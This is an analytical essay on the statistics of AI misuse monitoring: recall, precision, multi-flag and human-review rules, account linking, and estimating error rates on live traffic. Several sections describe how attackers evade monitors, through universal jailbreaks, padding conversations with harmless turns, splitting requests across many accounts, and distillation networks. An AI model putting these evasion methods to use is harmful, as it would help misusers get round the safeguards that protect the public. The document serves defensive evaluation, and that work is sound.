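Greenblatt's post began as a comment on Aidan O'Gara's 2023 post *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. A commenter there liked the plan but objected that it still relied on automated monitors, which attackers often defeat, and calculated the cost of having people read every request instead. If a subscriber sends 300 requests a month and each takes 15 seconds to read, this costs $6.25 per subscriber at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour, out of a $20 subscription. Automated screening could cut this by 99%, but the commenter doubted that unreliable screening would save much without letting attacks through.

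Greenblatt answered with the calculation above, which shows that a monitor can miss most attacks and still be useful. The commenter accepted that existing models could probably meet the standard, but described it as "5% precision" and a 0.1% false positive rate, when the 5% is actually recall. With 1 malicious user in 100,000, the precision of the monitor's flags on requests is 0.05%. A precision of 5% would be impossible at that false positive rate, since even perfect recall would give only about 1%. Someone who took "5% precision" literally would expect one in 20 flags to be an attack, but the actual figure is about one in 2,000.

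### Requiring several flags

A company can raise precision by acting only after several flags. If a monitor flags each of n requests independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k flags is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k requests get the flags. For two flags in 100 requests there are 4,950 ways, so for a malicious user the chance is 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98, or 8.1%.

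| Flags in 100 requests | Malicious user (5% per request) | Harmless user (0.1% per request) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 90.48% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 9.06% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.45% |
| 3 or more | 88.2% | 0.015% |

The next table applies different minimums to the same ten million users.

| Flags required | Malicious users caught, of 100 | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 952,000 | 0.01% |
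| 2 | 96 | 46,400 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 88 | 1,500 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 74 | 36 | 67% |

Requiring three flags misses 11 of the 99 attackers but removes more than 99.8% of the false alarms. It also gives attackers more time. The third flag comes at the 60th request on average, and by then the attacker has most of the answers the attack needs.

These figures are too optimistic, because some harmless users send far more requests than others. Someone who sends 1,000 requests has an 8% chance of collecting three flags by accident. If 1% of harmless users are that active, about 8,000 of them reach three flags and precision falls to 0.9%. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on catching people who copy a model by collecting its answers, measures false alarms per session of 50 queries as well as per query, because the per-query rate may understate the risk for heavy users. Counting flags separately in each block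 of 100 requests would cut the heavy user's risk from 8% to about 0.15%.

Waiting for more flags filters out harmless users who were flagged by chance, but it does little for specialists whose ordinary work keeps setting off the monitor. Suppose the average false positive rate is still 0.1%, but the monitor flags 2% of the requests from the 1% of harmless users who work in virology or a similar field. About a third of these specialists, or 32,000 people, then reach three flags, and precision is below 0.3%.

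A company could instead measure what share of a user's messages are suspicious. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores a conversation by adding the weight of its most suspicious pattern to 0.45 times the share of turns that match any pattern, and blocks it at 0.7. None of 60 conversations with one suspicious turn among harmless ones reached that level. But if a conversation matches only a weak pattern worth 0.3, about 89% of its turns must match before the system blocks it, so an attacker could stay below the limit by adding harmless turns. Counting suspicious messages is more resistant to such padding but is unfair to heavy users.

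The system caught 90.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.2%. Its precision was 81.5% on a test set in which 588 of 10,654 conversations were attacks. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 0.75%. All but nine of the attacks came from WildJailbreak, so the test probably provides little evidence of how well the system catches attacks that build up slowly over a conversation.

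For AI agents, the natural unit may be a whole task. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026) set a probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of benign traces, which are complete records of an agent's work. At this threshold the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful parts of traces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. If a trace had 100 parts and false alarms were independent, the probe could flag only about 0.05% of benign parts without exceeding the 5% limit. Dividing 93.1% by 5% therefore doesn't give a valid likelihood ratio, because the recall is for parts and the false alarm limit is for whole traces.

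### Human review before a ban

Human review can serve as a confirming check on flagged users. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the malicious users they examine and wrongly judge 1% of the harmless ones to be malicious. If they examine everyone with at least one flag, the company bans 94 attackers and about 9,500 harmless users, so 99% of its bans are wrong. If they examine only users with three flags, it bans 84 attackers and 15 harmless users. Even careful reviewers can't make up for a very low base rate among the people they examine, but they work well once a rule such as requiring three flags has raised that rate.

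Reviewers can also use context that a monitor lacks. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged account using the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. The company may then ban the user's other accounts as well, and users can appeal. OpenAI has also tested GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations before any review.

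Reporting a user to the police needs a further threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, a human reviewer examined it, and the company banned the user. The monitor and the ban worked as Greenblatt's plan requires, but OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan by the user. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as CP24 (2026) reports. OpenAI said it would have referred the account to the police under its revised rules.

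### When one evasion works every time

The 99.4% figure assumes that each malicious request has an independent 5% chance of being caught. But a monitor can miss all of a user's requests for the same reason, just as two layers can miss the same attacks. Suppose 95% of attackers know a disguise that always works, and the monitor catches every request from the other 5%. Recall per request is still 5%, but the monitor catches only 5% of attackers instead of 99.4%.

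Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes. If an attacker uses ten disguises for ten requests each, and each disguise either always works or always fails, the monitor has only ten independent chances to catch the attacker. It then catches 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, of such attackers.

The independence assumption fails if a universal jailbreak also gets past the monitor. Red-teamers have found such jailbreaks for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers.

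Greenblatt replies that finding such a method takes many attempts, and a ban cuts the search short. An attacker has to fool the model and several monitors at once. The attacker also can't see the review, and so may not learn that an attempt failed until they are banned. Suppose 1 technique in 20 always works, and trying any other leads to a ban half the time. Someone who tries techniques one after another has about a 10% chance of finding one that always works before being banned.

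This reply is weaker if the attacker can open new accounts. In the same example, the chance of success rises to 63% with ten accounts and 95% with 30. An attacker can also practise on a freely available model, where nobody issues bans, and then use what works. Greenblatt's test accounts for this second problem by letting the red team build a copy of the defences from open models and practise on it. The defences pass only if the team is very likely to be caught before it completes about 50 varied requests.

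If misses were independent and recall were 5%, a monitor would flag such a team 92% of the time. A much lower rate in the test would be evidence that the team had found a way to evade the monitor repeatedly. This makes the test more informative than another estimate of recall on single requests.

Fast repairs can restore some independence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are low enough. In its example, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and experts judge that a novice can use only three answers a day. A novice who needs 100 answers would then need a jailbreak that survives more than a month of updates. But the developer can only retrain against jailbreaks it knows about, so one that nobody reports and no classifier detects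 could last much longer.

### New accounts after a ban

Companies have had trouble keeping banned users out. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. New accounts replaced banned ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That network also mixed its distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers, which is the padding that defeats a monitor based on shares.

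Those companies had far more resources than a small group of would-be terrorists, and Greenblatt's passport check would make each new account harder to get. A ban is therefore better seen as delaying an attack than as ending it. In Clymer and colleagues' main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to the recorded length of their attack whenever they would have been banned. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks to find out how much time to add.

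Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the attack takes 20 days without safeguards. If a monitor has 5% recall and every flag leads to a ban, the attacker loses about five accounts. The attack then takes about 25 days if each account takes a day to replace. If each takes a month, the attack takes about 170 days, and many people would give up. The same monitor is therefore much more valuable with strong identity checks, which make accounts slower to replace.

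Splitting an attack between accounts also defeats the several-flags rule. If the attacker sends five requests from each of 20 accounts, the chance that any account collects three flags is about 2%, compared with 88% if one account sends all 100. The company then has to work out which accounts belong together. In one of the campaigns, individual prompts could look harmless, but Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a case in which the company banned a cluster of accounts even though their users had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

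Linking accounts can turn a poor signal into a good one. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which covers fraud on an online platform rather than AI misuse, only 16% of the users with a certain warning sign were abusive. Flagging every user with the sign would have produced more than 20,000 alerts in a day. When the system looked for places where many such users converged, precision rose to 93.7%, and the system still caught about 90% of the abusers who showed the sign. This raised the odds that a flagged user was abusive 78-fold. The same improvement would raise a precision of 0.01% to only 0.8%, so linking accounts would not be enough by itself when attackers are as rare as in the example here.

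Links between accounts also don't reveal what the requests are for. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that monitoring a user's requests across conversations helps, but that attackers can often still evade it by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

A large number of attackers would be a problem even without evasion. If 200 groups each had a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 70%. Greenblatt therefore proposes that if more than three FBI investigations into bioweapon attempts are open at once, the company should shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

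That rule works only if companies report what they find. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the Wall Street Journal found in July 2026 that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that the law did not require it to. Many of these users may have been curious rather than dangerous, but without referrals there would be no investigations to count.

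### Harms that need a few answers, or very many

The case for a weak monitor depends heavily on how many answers an attack needs. The table assumes independent misses throughout.

| Answers needed | Chance of at least one flag at 5% recall | Recall needed for a 99.4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 23% | 64% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

Greenblatt acknowledges that between 1 and 30 very good answers might be enough for some attacks, for example if the model supplied a clever overall plan. He doubts that this would help bioterrorists much, but calls it a possible crux. A commenter on his post worried that a handful of answers from later models that surpass human experts could be dangerous, and would also attract governments with the means to mount better attacks. One reply suggested that people could check every request to a narrow system that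 designs viruses or proteins. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm.

With so few answers, catching the user afterwards may be too late, so the classifier has to block the request itself. Repeated attempts then help the attacker. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A model with a 99% chance of resisting each attempt would have a 37% chance of resisting all 100 of 100 independent attempts.

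Cybercrime is different because thousands of people already do it for a living. Greenblatt expects AI to add to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper, so what matters is the total amount of help that criminals get. He suggests that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping malicious requests below about 100,000. A few successful attackers would not be a disaster, and human reviewers might need to read only the most suspicious 0.01% of requests. But a company probably can't demand a passport from every user of its main model, so bans would be weaker. Greenblatt recommends that the company estimate the total damage and introduce identity checks if the estimate gets too high.

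When new accounts are easy to get, recall on each request becomes important again. If the company bans an account at its first flag, a criminal gets an average of 19 answers per account at 5% recall and would need about 5,300 accounts to get all 100,000 answers. At 20% recall, the average falls to four answers per account, and the criminal would need 25,000 accounts. The largest network that Anthropic found had more than 20,000 accounts.

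## Estimating error rates when attacks are rare

The calculations so far assume that the base rate, recall and false positive rate are known, but a company running a classifier on live traffic can't observe any of them directly. It can count the requests the classifier flags and pay people to read some of the requests. That is usually enough to put an upper bound on the false positive rate and estimate precision. Recall on real attacks is much harder to measure, because the missed attacks are among the requests that nobody reads.

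### What a flag rate reveals

The flag rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms, each as a share of all requests:

flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f

In the running example, this is 0.009% + 0.9999%, or 1.0089%. Solving the equation for π gives an estimate of the base rate:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for medical screening tests. With the exact rates from the running example, it gives the right answer, 0.0089% / 89% = 0.01%. But because nearly all the flags are false alarms, the formula subtracts two almost equal numbers, and a tiny error in f makes the estimate badly wrong.

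| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99% | 0.021% |
| 1.00% | 0.010% |
| 1.01% | −0.001% |

Measuring f precisely enough to tell these three rows apart would take almost four million benign requests. An error in recall affects the estimate much less. If the company believed recall was 80% instead of 90%, its estimate would be 0.011%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 9%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive.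 In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the equivalent rate for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative.

The estimate also becomes unstable when r − f, its denominator, is close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It fails completely if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check that flagged none of 100 test conversations with a food-ordering chatbot, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so no correction of its flag rate could have revealed these defects.

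Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ system has a flag rate of 0.05%, so its false positive rate on that traffic can be at most about 0.05%, but the flag rate doesn't determine precision. If recall is 90%, each row of the next table produces the same flag rate.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.005% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.041% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.049% | 1.8% |

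The company can find out which row is closest by reading a random sample of the flagged requests. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes this method for posts that Meta removes from Facebook and Instagram. Sometimes two people label each post, with a third to settle disagreements, and Meta reports the result as a 95% range. If 36 of 200 flagged requests were malicious, precision would be about 18%, with a range of 13% to 24%. Correct flags would then make up about 0.009% of all traffic and false alarms about 0.041%. Only recall, and therefore the base rate, would still be unknown.

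### How many labelled requests it takes

A test with no false alarms puts an upper bound on the false positive rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent benign requests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n. With no false alarms in 6,000 benign requests, the bound is about 0.05%. A single false alarm would raise it to about 0.08%.

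For a share that is neither zero nor one, such as a typical recall, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the share observed in n trials and z is 1.96, the 95% range is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Test result | 95% bound or range |
|---|---|
| No false alarms in 300 benign requests | false positive rate below 1% |
| No false alarms in 6,000 | below 0.05% |
| No false alarms in 300,000 | below 0.001% |
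| 90 of 100 attacks caught | recall of 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 attacks caught | recall of 88% to 92% |
| 9 of 10 attacks caught | recall of 60% to 98% |

The first row applies to Qwen3Guard, which flagged none of the 300 benign prompts in BELLS-O. Its true false positive rate could still be almost 1%, about the same as the first layer's in the running example.

Recalls of 83% and 94% give nearly the same precision, but a classifier with 83% recall lets through about three times as many attacks. The uncertainty is worse for a backstop, because only the attacks that the first layer misses count towards the estimate of its recall. If the first layer has 90% recall, a test with 100 attacks leaves about ten for the backstop, so the last row of the table applies. Leaving 100 for the backstop would take about 1,000 attacks.

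Small samples are also a problem when a company splits its results by type of misuse. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used language models to sort thousands of security incidents into 20 categories, then checked some of the labels by hand. Estimated precision ranged from 93% in two categories to 13% in another. One category had a single checked label, and the 90% interval for its precision ran from 3% to 78%.

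### Looking for missed attacks

The first layer in the running example passes about 990,000 requests, 10 of them malicious. Someone who read these at random would find about one miss per 100,000 requests, which would take more than 400 hours at 15 seconds per request. If the reader found nothing in 300,000 requests, the company could only conclude that misses were probably rarer than 1 in 100,000. Meta has the same difficulty with rare violations, for which it publishes only an upper limit (*Prevalence*, 2025).

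A language model can do the first reading, but when attacks are rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real attacks it finds. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the measured violations are false. On the passed traffic in the running example, a labeller with 90% recall and the same false positive rate would report about 1,000 missed attacks, only nine of them real. People can check those 1,000 in about four hours instead of reading a million requests. The labeller may still miss the same disguised attacks as the classifiers.

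Another remedy is to read more of the requests that look suspicious, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If readers check half of the requests in a group, each miss they find there counts as two. Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label by favouring content with high risk scores. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that also updates the choice of items as labels come in, for problems where positives can be as rare as one in a million.

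The method works badly for attacks that don't look suspicious. Suppose that six of the 10 missed attacks are among the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores, and the other four are spread over the remaining 980,000. People read 5,000 requests from each group. On average they find three attacks in the first group, which count as six. They have only a 2% chance of finding one in the second, where each would count as 196. The estimate is right on average, but it will usually be about six and occasionally about 200. A score from a different type of classifier may help by ranking some of those four attacks much higher.

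A company can also plant attacks by sending known malicious requests through the live system. It knows how many it sent, and the test covers all the layers as they actually run, including human reviewers. Ho and colleagues note that hiding test attacks among people's routine interactions makes a test more realistic but raises issues of consent. Planted attacks measure recall only on attacks like the planted ones, so they should cover different languages, disguises and kinds of misuse.

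Red-teaming finds attacks that the company didn't think of, and these can go into later recall tests, although red-teaming doesn't itself measure recall. To keep such a test fair, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been in the classifiers' training data.

Running a classifier silently on live traffic before launch shows its flag rate, and staff can read a sample of the flags to estimate precision. This gives little information about recall, because the sample leaves out attacks the classifier missed. Precision may also change after launch, since attackers have no reason to adapt to a classifier that doesn't block them.

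All methods that involve reading live traffic require permission to read it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that contracts and privacy rules often forbid this. They instead use other, labelled data to train a second model that predicts whether a classifier's decision was correct. They tested it on classifiers that missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs on average across 13 public datasets. For the weakest classifier, the best version of the model judged 84% of decisions correctly, while assuming that every decision was right would have been correct 58% of the time. For another classifier, the same version beat that assumption on only 6 of the 13 datasets. Attacks are also far more common in such datasets than in live traffic, where even a few wrong predictions per thousand would outnumber the real misses.

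### A test set that gave the wrong rates

A large test set can still be misleading. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own defence for AI systems that call external tools. The test set had 5,000 records, but about two thirds were texts placed inside one of five fixed templates, and many were duplicates.

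| Records | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| 1,255 distinct texts without a template | 85.8% | 21.1% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision in the second row is half that in the first. Recall also varied with the source of the records. It was 86.2% for original texts, 97.0% for transformed ones and 99.9% for those labelled synthetic.

The templates explain much of the difference. Four of them appeared only around malicious texts and contained phrases such as "hidden instruction", while the fifth appeared only around benign texts. A rule that looked only for the four malicious templates caught 73% of the attacks with no false alarms, better than a set of 93 patterns written to detect attacks. In the audit, the defence flagged 3% of benign texts when they were inside the benign template and 21% of the same texts without it.

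The result also depended on what counted as a flag. The defence could allow a request, block it or refer it to a person, and the figures above count referrals as flags. If only blocks count, the false positive rate falls from 11.7% to 1.5% and recall falls from 94.8% to 0.8%. The system referred 68.5% of all requests to a person, which can't be calculated from either pair of figures alone.

This choice also hid the effect of a second layer, a language model that reviewed some of the referrals. Adding the model left recall and the false positive rate unchanged, because it only turned referrals into blocks. But it did this for 1,492 requests, 1,443 of them malicious, and raised the precision of blocks from 55% to 95%.

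Some of the labels were wrong too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight supposed false alarms chosen at random, and one was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. They also tuned the thresholds on the same records, so even the figures for distinct texts are probably too favourable.

### Thresholds from public chats

A threshold that flags a given share of one public collection of chats may flag a quite different share of another. Karne's thresholds for five classifiers, each set to flag 1% of benign prompts from WildChat, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Keeping the rate at 1% on LMSYS required stricter thresholds, which increased the number of harmful requests that gpt-oss-safeguard missed from 162 to 270 out of 344.

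The two collections differ in ways that could affect the scores. English made up 46% of the WildChat prompts and 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details. Karne also left out long prompts and conversations marked as toxic, both of which a live service receives. The error can also go the other way, as it did when Anthropic's classifiers flagged a smaller share of the company's production traffic than of WildChat.

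Chance also makes low flag rates hard to estimate. A threshold set to flag 0.1% of 10,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, even if the traffic doesn't change.

Because of the flag-rate identity, a company can set the threshold on its own recent traffic without labelling it. When attacks are rare, a classifier that flags 0.1% of that traffic has a false positive rate there of at most about 0.1%, whatever the exact number of attacks.

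### When the base rate changes

A measured precision applies only to the period in which the company measured it, because the base rate of attacks can change. News of a jailbreak may lead thousands of people to try it, and attackers have more reason to use a more capable model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have spread from state-backed groups to criminals and hacktivists. Blocking can also raise the base rate if refused attackers reword their requests and try again.

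Recall can also fall as attackers learn to avoid a classifier, and the flag rate may barely change. In the running example, a drop in recall from 90% to 10% would reduce the flags per million requests from 10,089 to 10,009, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 100. Such a drop is easier to detect when the classifier has few false positives. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would take the count from 190 to 110, which is much too large a change to be chance.

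*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes comparing the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one and raising an alarm if they differ too much. This could reveal a new group of users or a new language, but probably not ten attackers in a million requests, because they would hardly affect the distribution.

Independent detection methods can reveal missed attacks. Anthropic now has Claude give a short safety assessment after each response, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that these assessments uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. At a 1% false positive rate, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labelled high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they would overstate recall if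 both methods missed the same attacks.

### What a developer should publish

Ho and colleagues ask developers to publish both error rates together, at a stated threshold and base rate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş add a checklist for systems with several stages. For a secondary classifier, a useful report would include:

- which requests the classifier receives, what happens when it flags one, and what share of traffic the system answers, refuses, reroutes or refers to a person
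- how the developer chose the threshold, and on what data
- the flag rate on live traffic, by request and by user, with dates
- precision in a random sample of flags, with a 95% range and the rules for deciding what counts as malicious
- for a backstop, recall on attacks that the other layers let through, with the number and sources of those attacks
- for a confirming check, the share of false alarms it clears and the share of real attacks it releases
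- false positive rates for the users it affects most, such as biologists or security researchers
- how many passed requests people read, how they chose them, and how many misses they found
- the results of red-teaming on the current version of the whole system
- precision over a plausible range of base rates

Developers have good reason to withhold details of successful attacks, since others could copy them. But error rates are of little use to an attacker, and an outside evaluator could check them against the unpublished examples.
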